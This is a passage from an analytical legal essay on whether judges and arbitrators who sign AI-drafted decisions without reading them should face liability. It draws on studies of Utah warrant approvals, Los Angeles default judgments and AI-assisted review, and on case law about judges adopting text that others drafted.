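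Some of the seminar's other participants were more favourable to liability. Kenneth Clarkson noted that the US Small Business Administration was supposed to lend to businesses that banks considered too risky, yet its borrowers repaid more reliably than the banks' did. If rejected businesses could sue, the agency's officials might take the risks that Congress intended. Officials can therefore be too timid even when they face no liability, and the effect of making them liable depends on who can sue. Henry Manne rejected the premise that employees never benefit from their good decisions, arguing that the labour market rewards them. That may be true of company managers and some arbitrators, but it is much less plausible for a judge on a fixed salary.

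Jerry Mashaw, a Yale law professor whose work on official liability was the subject of the seminar, proposed a compromise in which officials who acted negligently would forfeit part of their salary to the people they had harmed. The penalty would be large enough to encourage care but too small to frighten officials out of doing their jobs. Epstein objected that few victims would sue for such small sums, and that nobody could calculate the right percentage for every official and every error. He suggested that absolute immunity combined with informal sanctions at work might give the best incentives overall, but called the question empirical.

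The objection about small sums is convincing, though a legislature could answer it by making the official pay the winner's legal fees. Epstein's alternative relies on superiors noticing bad work, but they may not notice an unread draft, because a machine can produce polished text that nobody has checked.

Defensive judging is a strong argument against general liability for wrong decisions, but a weaker one against a narrow rule on fake authorities and invented evidence. A judge can avoid liability under the narrow rule by checking that the cited cases exist, which is what the rule is meant to encourage. Ruling for the richer party would not help, because the cases have to exist whoever wins. Losing parties might still bring baseless suits, but a court could dismiss most of them quickly by checking whether the cited case or witness exists. The rule would do nothing about unread drafts that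 cite only real cases but contain bad reasoning.

### Fear of reversal as a substitute

Appeals may give judges some of the same incentives without exposing them to suits. Shavell (1995), in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, argues that appeals correct mistakes cheaply because they use what litigants already know. A party can tell at once that the judge has quoted a witness who never testified, whereas an outside inspector would have to read the whole record. A successful appeal also reduces L, since the party loses only the time and money spent correcting the error.

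*The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives* (Shavell 2006) shows that the threat of appeal can improve decisions even if nobody appeals. In its basic model, the adjudicator prefers an incorrect result, and the loser can pay to have a higher court correct it. Suppose the correct award is $50,000, an appeal costs each side $20,000, and the judge would like to award $100,000. The defendant will appeal any award above $70,000, so the judge awards $70,000. If an appeal cost each side only $5,000, the judge could award no more than $55,000 without prompting one. The threat costs nothing when nobody appeals, while random inspections cost money even when the decisions are sound.

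The model depends on several conditions:

- **Cheap appeals.** The judge can depart from the correct result by as much as an appeal costs the loser.
- **Informed litigants.** The parties must know what the correct decision would have been.
- **A predictable higher court.** If nobody can tell what that court will do, the judge aims at its average decision instead of the right one.
- **Two opposing parties.** If only one side can appeal, nobody challenges mistakes in that side's favour. Shavell gives the example of claims for social security benefits.

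Machine-drafted decisions make the second condition especially hard to meet. A party can recognise an invented witness, but without a good lawyer may not notice an invented precedent or a misread contract.

A more basic difficulty is that Shavell's adjudicator knows the right answer and is tempted to depart from it. A reviewer who has not read the draft does not know that it is wrong, and so cannot foresee the appeal. In the basic model, the personal penalty for being reversed makes no difference, because the judge always avoids provoking an appeal. When judges cannot predict who will appeal, some reversals occur, and a larger penalty brings decisions closer to the correct result. An inattentive reviewer is closer to this second situation, and fear of reversal can make such a reviewer check more, but only if reversals are likely and unpleasant enough.

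Whether appeals can replace liability depends heavily on how often parties appeal in practice. In the worked example, suppose that 30% of errors lead to a reversal, that the embarrassment and lost prospects from each reversal are as bad for the judge as losing $15,000, and that conscience adds $1,500 for every error. This gives the private stake of $6,000 per error. If only 15% of errors led to a reversal, perhaps because more of the parties had no lawyer, the stake would fall to $3,750. The judge would then stop checking the first tool's drafts, and the expected harm would rise from $3,333 to $5,000.

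The penalty may also be smaller than $15,000. Higher courts often reverse judges over reasonable disagreements about the law, so a reversal is not necessarily a sign of carelessness. Some judges may even take less care because they expect a higher court to correct their mistakes.

Arbitrators have even less reason to fear reversal, because the losing party cannot ordinarily appeal a mistake of law. Apart from conscience, their main private stake is their reputation with the parties and lawyers who might appoint them again. That can be a powerful incentive for an arbitrator who depends on repeat business, but only if the parties find out that the arbitrator did not read the draft.

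## Do protected reviewers check what they sign?

Judges in Utah typically take about three minutes to approve a search warrant, and some approvals are so quick that the judge cannot have read the document. These judges are immune from lawsuits and sign text that someone else wrote, so their habits give some idea of how a protected reviewer might treat a machine's draft. But neither the Utah data nor any known experiment shows how much of the haste is due to immunity.

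### Search warrants in Utah

American police generally need a judge's approval to search a home. An officer swears to a written statement, called an affidavit, and the judge decides whether it shows probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to expect evidence of a crime. In Utah this happens online. The officer chooses a template and fills in the facts. The judge on call opens the application and either denies it with a reason or approves it and issues a warrant that the system has already mostly filled in.

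The system records, to the second, when the judge opens each warrant application and when the judge decides. De Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley (2025) used these timestamps in *Unwarranted Warrants?* to study 33,465 applications that 119 judges handled between March 2017 and January 2020. The median review took three minutes and three seconds, and more than one in ten took a minute or less. Judges approved 93% of applications on first submission and 98% eventually, excluding applications that officers withdrew. Maximo Langer, reviewing the study in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, notes that the rates fall to 90% and 97% if withdrawn applications are counted.

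The high approval rates are weak evidence that judges don't check what they sign, because probable cause is a low standard and officers have good reason to submit applications that will succeed. The speed of the reviews is more troubling. An average adult would need just over four minutes to read the median affidavit, which has 979 words, but the median approval took two minutes and 50 seconds. De Figueiredo and colleagues conclude that judges skimmed or did not finish at least half of the affidavits they approved. However, much of a typical affidavit is standard wording or a description of the officer's career. The median factual part is 465 words and takes about two minutes to read, so a judge who went straight to the facts would often have had time to read them.

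The study also found almost no relationship between an affidavit's length and the time a judge spent on it. The correlation was 0.069, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one, and it was no higher when the researchers counted only the factual part. In UConn Today's *UConn Study of Warrant Reviews Exposes Need for Reform*, de Figueiredo said this suggests that judges "are only doing a perfunctory reading".

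That conclusion may be too strong. The clock keeps running if a judge opens an application and then answers the phone or goes to dinner, and the researchers excluded only reviews longer than 60 hours. A few hundred long interruptions could hide a real relationship in this kind of statistic. Medians are much less sensitive to interruptions, and they do rise with length:

| Type of crime in the warrant | Median length | Median approval time |
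|---|---|---|
| Motor vehicle | 659 words | 1 min 58 s |
| Property | 1,149 words | 3 min 22 s |
| Violent | 1,190 words | 3 min 17 s |
| Vice or morals | 1,416 words | 3 min 49 s |

These figures imply reading speeds of about 335 to 370 words a minute, which is fast but possible for an experienced lawyer. Length was also a statistically significant predictor of review time after the researchers controlled for other factors.

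Several innocent explanations account for little of the speed. Drunk-driving warrants are short and similar to one another, and they are urgent because the body breaks down alcohol. Leaving them out raised the median approval time by only 21 seconds. Leaving out resubmitted applications raised it by three seconds.

The fastest approvals are the hardest to defend. One judge took 46 seconds to approve a night-time search in which police could enter without knocking. To read the affidavit of nearly 2,700 words in that time, the judge would have had to read about 3,500 words a minute. Another judge took 39 seconds to approve a warrant that named no owner or location and let police seize a "rose gold iPhone with a clear case and broken screen protector". The affidavits for warrants approved within a minute were about as long as the rest.

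De Figueiredo and colleagues nevertheless reject the idea that the judges were purely rubber-stamping. Judges denied about 6% of first submissions and typically took more than twice as long to deny an application as to approve one. Some approved nearly every application, while others approved fewer than 80%, and in one district the slowest judges typically took nine or ten times as long as the fastest. Former prosecutors took longer and approved less often. All these judges had the same immunity, so it cannot explain the differences between them. Some evidently check much more carefully than the law gives them a financial reason to.

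The study has three limits as a guide to machine drafting. Police officers wrote the affidavits under oath, and judges might trust a machine more or less than they trust the police. The researchers closely read 231 approved warrants, along with 40 of the fastest approvals, and found several with weak grounds, but they did not calculate an error rate. Most importantly, the study had no comparison group of judges who could be sued, so the haste could come from heavy workloads or the absence of an opposing party rather than from immunity. The software probably doesn't explain the haste, because a 1985 study of 84 warrant proceedings found a median length of just over two minutes.

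### Default judgments in Los Angeles

An audit of debt cases in Los Angeles provides the error rate missing from the Utah study. When a defendant does not respond to a lawsuit, the court can grant the plaintiff a *default judgment* without a trial. Only 6% of defendants in the city's debt collection cases respond, so the court's check is often the only one. The court's attorneys spend an estimated four minutes on each request, verifying more than a dozen requirements in a file that averages 55 pages.

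For their audit, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, had trained law students re-examine 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. Three students checked each case independently, and the majority view counted. They found that:

- 4% of the judgments should have been refused, for example because the debt was too old;
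- 10% should have been for a smaller amount;
- 32% contained errors that the creditor should have corrected first.

In a random sample of 92 requests, the court had granted every one, including six with defects serious enough for refusal.

The students spent an average of 14 minutes on each case. The court handles as many as 30,000 such requests a year, so giving each one 14 minutes would take about 7,000 hours of staff time instead of 2,000. Making judges liable for the errors would not add staff time, though it might give them a reason to demand more staff or leave more cases waiting.

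### Judges often disregard risk scores

Research on criminal courts suggests that judges do not simply follow machine recommendations. Many American judges receive a computer-generated score estimating how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or commit another crime. Critics feared that automation bias would lead judges to follow the scores and overlook evidence that contradicted them.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed the evidence and found that risk scores have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions. The first randomised trial in a working court covered 1,891 cases. Judges who received a score followed its recommendation 70% of the time, but they were no better or worse than other judges at telling which defendants would reoffend. Many of the recommendations presumably matched what the judges would have done anyway.

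The economists Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac (2024) studied a sentencing score that Virginia introduced to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, they found that judges often departed from the score's advice and that its influence faded over time. If judges had been growing dependent on the score, its influence should have increased.

But judges can disregard a machine without checking it. In Virginia, judges tended to be more lenient than the score implied towards defendants who were married or had jobs, but gave Black defendants longer sentences than it implied. Another study, of 62 judges, found that some made better decisions than the algorithm when they overrode it. Those judges seemed to use relevant details that it lacked, such as aggravating circumstances. The less successful judges were more likely to jail people for having an out-of-state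 address, which predicted little.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi argue that this evidence should ease fears of automation bias. Their reading is fair for risk scores, but their review excludes tools that draft documents.

### Why a draft is harder to reject than a score

A judge who receives a risk score still has to make the decision and can ignore the score with almost no extra effort, whereas rejecting a finished draft means having to write another one.

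Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, present a model that shows why this matters. A person can either accept an AI system's answer or solve the problem alone. A correct answer earns a reward γ, a wrong one costs a penalty β, and solving the problem alone costs effort λ. If P(AI) and P(H) are the chances that the AI system and the human are right, a rational person accepts the AI's answer whenever

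P(AI) ≥ P(H) − λ/(γ + β).

People will therefore accept answers from a system they know is less accurate than they are, as long as the gap in accuracy is at most λ/(γ + β).

This difference can be large. In the earlier worked example, writing a decision by hand cost the judge $2,000 in time, and the judge's private stake was $6,000. On those figures, the judge will accept the draft unless writing by hand would improve accuracy by more than 33 percentage points. If overriding a risk score takes three minutes, worth $10, the judge will override it for an improvement of less than 0.2 points. A judge who had to pay the full $100,000 cost of an error would write the decision by hand for an improvement of just over two points.

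The model overstates the problem because it leaves out the option of checking and correcting a draft. But a draft is harder to correct than a score. The judge probably already has an opinion on the one question a score covers, while a draft may contain hundreds of separate claims about the facts and the law.

Some faults in a draft are also invisible to a careful reader. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, such as a fake citation, from errors of omission, such as a missing leading case or important fact. Nothing in the text reveals an omission, so a reviewer can find one only by redoing the research. A judge could read every word of a draft, look up every source and still sign a decision that ignores the strongest argument for the losing side.

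Utah's warrants resemble machine drafts more than risk scores do. A judge can agree with the officer by issuing a warrant that is already mostly written, but has to explain any disagreement. That may be one reason judges so often override scores but rarely turn down warrants.

### Experiments with AI tools for legal work

In the largest experiment with judges, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026, *Courts of Tomorrow*) randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges in Pakistan to three groups. Two groups received JudgeGPT, a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4 models and linked to about 129,000 Pakistani judgments and statutes. One of these groups was also trained to use it, while the other took a general course on technology and law. The third group took only the general course.

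Judges used the chatbot mainly for legal research and help with writing. Courts with more judges from the first group resolved more cases. At the median level of exposure, the increase was 1,848 cases a year, or 6.3%. The appeal rate fell slightly, and the written quality of judgments seemed to improve a little.

These results are encouraging, but they do not show whether judges caught the chatbot's mistakes. Appeals can miss mistakes because parties appeal only if they notice an error and think it worth contesting. The researchers measured quality by having an AI model compare opinions that the same judge wrote before and after the training. Two experienced lawyers, taken together, agreed with the model's choices 71% of the time. However, a clear and well-organised opinion can still rely on a case that does not exist. The training also included instructions to verify the chatbot's output,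 so the results may not apply to judges who start using a chatbot on their own.

Worledge and colleagues came closer to measuring whether reviewers check. They built an AI assistant for the Los Angeles court that recommends a finding on whether a debt case meets each legal requirement and links its reasons to quotations from the file. They then trained 66 law students to review default judgments and gave some of them the assistant. Each student had up to ten minutes for each of 12 cases.

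Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and took 26% less time. They caught most of the assistant's errors, which arose naturally and were not planted. They also accepted a few wrong recommendations on points that students without it got right. In six reviews where the creditor had not properly documented who had owned the debt, each group missed the problem three times.

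The assistant's design probably helped. Students could check a recommendation by reading the quotation beside it instead of searching 55 pages. They also had to answer a separate question about each requirement, whereas a judge can adopt a finished draft with one signature. The experiment is therefore better evidence for this way of presenting an AI's work than for human review in general.

People may also check more after a bad experience. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) surveyed 380 Indian law students and found that those who had come across fabricated citations reported checking AI output more often. But the checking may have come first, since students who check more are more likely to find fabrications. The students may also check less than they reported.

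No experiment seems to have given judges, arbitrators or practising lawyers AI-written drafts with planted errors and counted how many errors they caught. A possible design comes from *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, in which Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked education experts to review identical student work with a score that was deliberately too harsh or too lenient. They randomly labelled the score as coming from a human or an AI system. A similar test could show whether judges examine a draft less closely when they believe a machine wrote it.

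### Does accountability make people check more?

The best-known early evidence that accountability reduces automation bias is a laboratory study, *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, 2000). Participants carried out a simulated flight task with an automated aid that was sometimes wrong. Those held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of the kind automation bias causes.

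This was social accountability, not a threat of damages. Immune judges already face some of it, because they usually have to give reasons and a higher court may criticise them. The finding suggests such pressure can help, but a judge who signs a machine's reasons can satisfy the duty to explain without thinking about the case.

Holstein and colleagues tested financial incentives. They recruited 180 people online to identify distorted images with advice from an AI system. Participants had five minutes for 30 images and could accept the AI's answer or choose their own for each one. The researchers divided them into three groups of 60, with different payment schemes but the same maximum payout of £1.80.

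| Payment for a correct answer | Share of AI answers accepted | Accuracy on all images | Accuracy where people usually beat the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6p, however reached | 50.5% | 64.3% | 49.9% |
| 3p, plus 3p if the person solved it alone | 13.0% | 63.2% | 48.2% |
| 3p, plus 6p for solving it alone when the AI was unsure | 19.9% | 65.3% | 57.3% |

Both bonuses greatly reduced people's reliance on the AI, but neither changed overall accuracy much. The targeted bonus raised it by one percentage point. Holstein and colleagues report this increase as statistically significant, but it is only 0.09 standard deviations, which would ordinarily be indistinguishable from chance with 60 people in each group. Accuracy improved more on images where people usually outperform the AI, though that result is also uncertain with groups of this size.

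The bonus for solving any image alone also led some people to choose to solve an image themselves and then enter the AI's answer to collect the extra money. Participants chose to solve an image themselves and then gave the same answer as the AI 45% of the time under that scheme, compared with 17% without a bonus. Some of these answers were no doubt honest agreement, but several participants admitted copying the AI for the money. A court that rewarded judges for recording time on a draft, or for changing it, could expect similar behaviour.

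The experiment supports the prediction that people rely on a machine less when independent work pays better. It is weaker evidence that incentives improve decisions, and it provides little evidence about the effect of lawsuits, because a bonus of a few pence is certain after each correct answer, while a damages claim would be rare, large and perhaps years away. The targeted bonus also depended on knowing when the AI was likely to be wrong, which is much harder to estimate for a legal judgment than for a picture.

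None of these studies isolates the effect of immunity. To do that, researchers would have to give similar reviewers the same drafts and vary only whether they could be made to pay for the errors they missed. In a laboratory, they could let some lawyers keep their whole fee and make others forfeit part of it for each serious error they miss. Outside the laboratory, they could compare arbitrators in Quebec, who can owe damages for gross carelessness, with those in the United States, who are almost always immune. But most awards are confidential, and the two groups differ in their law, their cases and probably their use of AI.

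## When do courts treat a signature as a rubber stamp?

Judges signed text written by other people long before AI, and losing parties have often objected. The decision usually stands, since courts presume that a judge who signs a text has thought about it and overturn the decision only on strong evidence to the contrary. Immunity does not block these challenges, because the losing party wants a new decision rather than damages. But the evidence that has persuaded courts is mostly copied passages, leftover mistakes and unfair procedure, and a fluent machine draft may show none of these.

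### Findings written by the winning side

An American federal judge who tries a case without a jury must set out findings of fact, and some judges ask the winner's lawyers to draft them. In *United States v. El Paso Natural Gas* (1964), a case about a merger of gas companies, the trial judge announced that the companies had won, said he would not write an opinion and told their lawyers to prepare the findings. They submitted 130, and he adopted them all word for word. The U.S. Supreme Court disliked the practice but said the findings were formally the judge's own and would stand if the evidence supported them. It still ruled against the merger on antitrust grounds.

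The U.S. Supreme Court returned to the subject in *Anderson v. Bessemer City* (1985). A North Carolina city had hired a man over a woman as its recreation director, and she sued for sex discrimination. The trial judge issued a short memorandum explaining why she had won and asked her lawyer to expand it into detailed findings. After the city objected to the lawyer's draft at length, the judge issued findings that differed considerably from it. A federal appeals court thought that findings produced this way deserved especially close scrutiny, and it reversed the judge's decision.

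The Supreme Court restored the teacher's victory. It criticised judges who adopt a winner's findings verbatim, particularly when those findings state conclusions without referring to the evidence. But it held that even verbatim findings count as the trial court's own, so an appeals court may reject them only if they are *clearly erroneous*. The appeal judges must have a "definite and firm conviction" that the trial judge made a mistake, and they cannot reject the findings just because they would have decided differently.

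One reason for this deference is that trial judges see the witnesses and become expert at finding facts. That reason applied well in *Anderson*, where the judge had reached the main conclusions before the lawyer drafted anything, but it is much less convincing when the judge has only signed a draft.

### When the opinion was not the court's own

*Bright v. Westmoreland* (2004), decided by the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit, is a rare case in which the losing party successfully challenged a judge's use of an opinion drafted by the other side. John Bright had sued county and city officials after a man on probation murdered his daughter. At an early conference, before Bright's response was due, the trial judge indicated that he planned to dismiss the suit. The defendants' lawyers then sent him a proposed opinion. He issued it almost unchanged, making minor edits, removing one sentence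 and adding a section on the claims against the murderer. The opinion rejected Bright's state-law claims under a statute that the defendants' motions had not relied on.

The Third Circuit reversed the decision, although Bright had raised the problem only in a footnote. It held that *Anderson* did not apply because that case concerned findings of fact, whereas an opinion explains why the judge reached the decision. The court called opinions "tangible proof to the litigants that the judge actively wrestled with their claims". It also objected to the procedure, citing Bright's undisputed claim that he had no chance to respond to the draft before the judge adopted it.

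After Bright's initial success, the case went back to the same judge, and in 2006 the Third Circuit upheld the dismissal of his federal claims.

In *Jefferson v. Upton* (2010), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a worse procedure. Lawrence Jefferson faced execution in Georgia for killing a co-worker. A car had run over his head when he was two, and he argued that his trial lawyers should have had him tested for brain damage. They said a psychologist had told them further investigation might be a waste of time. The psychologist swore he had never said so.

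According to Jefferson, the state judge then asked the prosecution's lawyers to write the decision, without telling the defence. The state did not dispute this. The judge adopted their wording verbatim. The text accepted the trial lawyers' account and discussed statements from a witness who had never testified.

Georgia's highest court upheld the decision, and a federal appeals court treated its findings as presumptively correct. The U.S. Supreme Court told the appeals court to think again. It noted that it had never considered whether verbatim adoption is lawful when the judge does any of the following:

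- asks one side for the findings in private;
- gives the other side no opportunity to criticise them or submit its own;
- adopts findings containing signs that the judge may not have read them.

The Court left these questions open. A federal judge set aside Jefferson's death sentence in 2017, 25 years after the state judge signed the order, and an appeals court agreed in 2019.

Other prisoners have had less success. In a University of Texas study of 191 capital cases with disputed facts in Harris County, Texas, judges adopted the prosecutors' proposed findings verbatim in 96% of cases, according to the Death Penalty Information Center, a research organisation. In Ray Freeney's case, the judge received 204 proposed findings based on more than 800 pages of testimony and adopted them the next day, without giving the defence a chance to respond. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal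 in 2019. An Alabama court adopted an 89-page order one business day after receiving it and left the word "proposed" in the title.

Prosecutors may often have had the better case, so the Harris County figure does not prove the findings wrong. But judges thinking independently would surely have wanted to change a few words in more than 4% of the cases. Federal courts have still tended to defer to such findings, especially since Congress restricted their review of state convictions in 1996. Jefferson had filed his claim before the restrictions took effect.

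### How much copying is too much?

Courts in Canada, England and Singapore have measured the copying more precisely. The percentages turned out to be a poor guide to the result.

| Case | Who wrote the copied text | Share copied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Cojocaru* (Canada, 2013) | Plaintiffs' lawyers | 87% of paragraphs | No new trial |
| *Crinion* (England, 2013) | Claimant's lawyer | 94% of the text | Judgment stood |
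| *DJP v DJO* (Singapore, 2025) | Arbitrators in two related cases | At least 47% of paragraphs | Award set aside |

Eric Cojocaru suffered brain damage during his birth at a British Columbia hospital, and a trial judge awarded him and his mother C$4 million. Mondaq's *Judicial cut and paste as acceptable as ever* reports that 321 of the judgment's 368 paragraphs came from the plaintiffs' submissions. A provincial appeals court ordered a new trial for that reason, but the Supreme Court of Canada unanimously disagreed.

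Under the test summarized in the Supreme Court of Canada's *Bulletin of Proceedings* (2013), courts presume that a judge has acted with integrity and impartiality, and a challenger needs "cogent evidence" to show otherwise. The copying must lead a reasonable person to conclude that the judge did not consider the evidence and the issues independently. Copying without acknowledgement does not prove this. As quoted in Slaw's *Judicial Copying in Reasons for Judgment Isn’t Wrong of Itself* (2013), Chief Justice Beverley McLachlin observed that judges routinely borrow from earlier cases, the parties' arguments and their own law clerks. The danger is that the copied reasons may not be the judge's own.

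The trial judge in *Cojocaru* passed this test because he had rejected some of the plaintiffs' main arguments. Yet the Supreme Court overturned most of his findings of liability. Nobody had shown, for example, that the alleged negligence of two of the doctors had caused the injury. The Court treated his mistakes as ordinary errors, not as evidence that he had failed to think about the case. That was generous, since a judge who had worked through the evidence independently might well have noticed the missing causal link.

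The English Court of Appeal decided *Crinion v IG Markets* in the same month. A father and son had disputed trading debts of more than €2 million, and the trial judge found for the company. According to Kingsley Napley's *Court of Appeal criticises first-instance judgment for “plagiarism” of Counsel’s closing submissions* (2013), the judge had turned an electronic copy of the company's closing submissions into a judgment, keeping the structure and headings and making a small number of changes. Lord Justice Underhill called this "thoroughly bad practice". The court still dismissed the appeal, with some hesitation, because the judge's reasons for rejecting their defences were sufficiently clear.

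Another of the judges, Sir Stephen Sedley, said that information technology had made such copying "seductively easy" and "embarrassingly easy to demonstrate", according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Electronic plagiarism?* (2013). The father and son had simply compared the two documents.

According to a reader's comment on Slaw, Ontario's appeals court overturned a judgment copied from the lawyers' arguments in *Sorger v. Bank of Nova Scotia* (1998) because nothing indicated that the judge had tried to consider the case fairly.

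### Why the Singapore award did not survive

The Singapore Court of Appeal's *DJP and others v DJO* (2025) concerned a freight railway in India. Three contractors wanted extra payment from the company that managed the railway because the government had raised the minimum wage. Three retired Indian judges heard the arbitration and ruled for the contractors. The presiding arbitrator had also presided over two similar cases against the same company, and the tribunal used the awards from those cases as templates. At least 212 of the new award's 451 paragraphs came from the earlier awards.

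The copying left obvious mistakes. The tribunal quoted a price formula from a different contract and applied India's arbitration statute to interest and costs, although Singapore's governed the case. It cited about 60 authorities that neither side had raised. It also referred to a calculation that the railway company had submitted only in the earlier proceedings.

The contractors said that the templates were a harmless shortcut and that the mistakes had not affected the outcome. The court declined to weigh each mistake separately because the company was challenging the whole process. It asked whether a fair-minded and informed observer would reasonably suspect that the tribunal had prejudged the case, and found that they would, because someone who starts from an earlier decision may become anchored to it and fail to consider new arguments. The tribunal had summarised one of the company's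 defences as it stood in the earlier cases, leaving out a point the company had added.

The court also objected that the parties never had the chance to comment on the material from the other cases, and that the two co-arbitrators had not taken part in those cases. It added that if the co-arbitrators did not know about the templates, it was hard to see how they had missed some of the errors.

An arbitrator may still decide two related disputes the same way. The court contrasted the case before it with *CNQ v CNR*, where the parties could address the earlier award and the arbitrator explained how the two cases differed. It also thought copying from a textbook without credit would be unprofessional but would rarely make the process unfair.

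Arbitrators may face a stricter standard than judges because courts have fewer ways to correct an arbitrator's decision. In *Lim Chee Huat*, a Singapore trial judge had copied one side's submissions, including a typing error. The appeals court gave his reasoning no weight, examined the evidence itself and reached the same result. A court reviewing an arbitration award cannot decide the dispute again, so it has to insist on a fair process.

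The court said explicitly that it was not suggesting the tribunal had acted in bad faith. A party can therefore have an award set aside without proving bad faith, which it would have to prove to win damages from an arbitrator in England.

### The presumption of regularity

The parties in *Cojocaru* and *Crinion* had presented their cases in full before the judge copied anything, and both judgments contained some sign of independent thought. In *Bright* and *DJP* the losing party had no chance to answer the material behind the decision, and the outcome looked settled in advance. These facts mattered more than the amount of copying, but the losing party still had to prove them.

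Courts generally assume that officials have done their duty properly unless clear evidence shows otherwise. Americans call this the *presumption of regularity*. Courts also restrict how a party can look for that evidence. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), lawyers had questioned the Secretary of Agriculture about how he studied the record before fixing the fees of livestock agents. The U.S. Supreme Court said they should never have been allowed to, and compared him to a judge, whom nobody may question in that way.

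The rule stops every disappointed party from questioning the judge, but it also means the evidence has to come from elsewhere. In *Bright*, the defendants' lawyers confirmed that they had written the opinion and gave the Third Circuit a copy. Lim, D'Costa and Campbell point out in *Arbitration* that the copying in *DJP* came to light because the same company was a party to all three arbitrations. A company with no connection to the earlier cases would never have seen their confidential awards.

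### Warrants

The U.S. Supreme Court has said most plainly in its search warrant cases that a signature is not enough. In *United States v. Leon* (1984), it repeated that a magistrate must be neutral and detached, and must not serve "merely as a rubber stamp for the police". But *Leon* also made it much harder for a defendant to benefit from that principle, because prosecutors may use evidence obtained under a defective warrant if the police reasonably relied on the warrant.

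An exception applies if the magistrate wholly abandoned the judicial role, as in *Lo-Ji Sales v. New York* (1979). A town justice signed a warrant to search an adult bookshop, with most of the items to be seized left blank. He then spent nearly six hours in the shop with the police, deciding what they could take. The Court held that he had joined the search party, if not led it. Because this standard example of abandonment involves a magistrate who was far too active, it does not help a defendant who argues that the magistrate did too little.

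Defendants rarely succeed in arguing that a judge rubber-stamped a warrant, although there seems to be no reliable count. In *United States v. Breckenridge* (1986), the Fifth Circuit allowed the evidence even though the judge had not read the affidavit, because the officers reasonably believed that he had. The Eighth Circuit excluded evidence in *United States v. Decker* (1992), where the judge had not noticed that the warrant failed to say what the police could seize, a defect the officers could have seen.

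The Court in *Leon* wanted to discourage police misconduct and saw no reason to think that excluding evidence would make magistrates more careful. This is consistent with the economic model, since the magistrate loses very little when a prosecution fails. Under *Leon*, a warrant approved in less than a minute, like some in Utah, can still produce usable evidence.

### Invented cases in a signed order

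A losing party can challenge a decision more easily when it relies on authorities that do not exist. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (Georgia Court of Appeals, 2025), Nimat Shahid wanted to reopen her divorce. Her husband had notified her of the case only by publishing a notice, and she argued that he had not tried hard enough to find her. The trial judge refused. The order, which the husband's lawyer, Diana Lynch, appeared to have drafted, relied on two cases that do not exist.

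Lynch then defended the order with more fabricated citations. Legal AI Governance's *Shahid v. Esaam*, an entry in an online tracker of such incidents, reports that 11 of the 15 citations were fabricated. The appeals court threw out the order, told the trial court to hold a new hearing and fined Lynch $2,500, the most its rules allowed.

Shahid did not have to prove that the judge had not read the order. The fake cases were reason enough to vacate it, so she avoided the presumption that defeats most complaints about rubber-stamping. But only the lawyer paid a penalty. Eleven days later, a trial judge in Atlanta issued the Fulton County Superior Court's *Standing Order Regarding Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which covers the certification of citations in briefs and proposed orders. It applies to lawyers and to people who represent themselves. A certificate may stop some fake cases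 from reaching the judge, but it does not require the judge to check anything.

### A fluent draft with no source to find

Suppose a judge gives an AI system the file in a landlord-tenant dispute. The system drafts a 20-page judgment for the landlord, and the judge signs it without reading it. The draft summarises both sides' arguments, rejects one of the landlord's weaker points and cites only real cases that support its points. But it overlooks a letter that should have changed the result.

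The tenant would find little of the evidence that helped earlier litigants:

| Sign of rubber-stamping | Where it counted against the decision | In this draft |
|---|---|---|
| Wording taken from one side's papers | *Bright*, *Sorger* | Absent, because the wording is new |
| The loser's arguments missing | *DJP* | Absent, because the draft answers both sides |
| Mistakes left over from another case | *DJP* | Absent |
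| A witness or case that does not exist | *Jefferson*, *Shahid* | Absent |
| No chance to comment on the draft | *Bright* | Present, but the tenant may not know there was a draft |
| A decision made before hearing both sides | *Bright* | Absent if the judge waits for the last filing |

The draft would even supply evidence in the judge's favour. The Canadian court in *Cojocaru* relied on the fact that the judge had rejected some of the winner's arguments, and this draft does the same. The English court in *Crinion* looked for a clear explanation of why the loser had lost, which a language model can easily write. Both were reasonable signs of thought when a person had to think to produce them. Now a judge who spends days writing a short, clumsy decision could look less conscientious than one who signs a polished draft without reading it.

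The tenant could still argue on appeal that the letter makes the decision wrong. But in an American federal court, *Anderson* would require the appeal judges to accept the findings of fact unless they were clearly erroneous, even though the trial judge had never formed a view of the evidence.

If the tenant could prove that a machine wrote the judgment, *Bright* would be the best precedent. The Third Circuit objected to an opinion that was not the judge's own work, an objection that applies to a machine's text as well as a lawyer's. The judge could reply that the lawyers in *Bright* represented one side, whereas an AI system has no client, and that courts have long accepted opinions drafted by law clerks. That reply is strong if the judge read the draft and agreed with it, but it fails otherwise, because a judge must consider a clerk's draft too.

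A party to an arbitration could also rely on *DJP*, because a machine draft that proposes the outcome before the arbitrator has formed a view creates the same risk of anchoring as an old award. The analogy is imperfect, since a machine can write its draft from the papers in the case being decided. The argument would also be weaker against the American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator, because those parties have agreed to the process, while the Singapore court stressed that the parties before it had not. Losing parties in *LaPaglia* and *ARIHQ* raised the separate question of whether an arbitrator may let a machine decide at all.

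In either setting, the drafting system's log would probably be the decisive evidence, because it could show that the judge never opened the text. In *Bright*, the defendants' lawyers had the draft and gave it to the appeals court when it asked, but here only the judge's chambers and perhaps the vendor would have the log. Courts usually require strong evidence of misconduct before they allow anyone to investigate how a judge reached a decision, and the tenant would have none without the log.

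## When does machine drafting become unlawful delegation?

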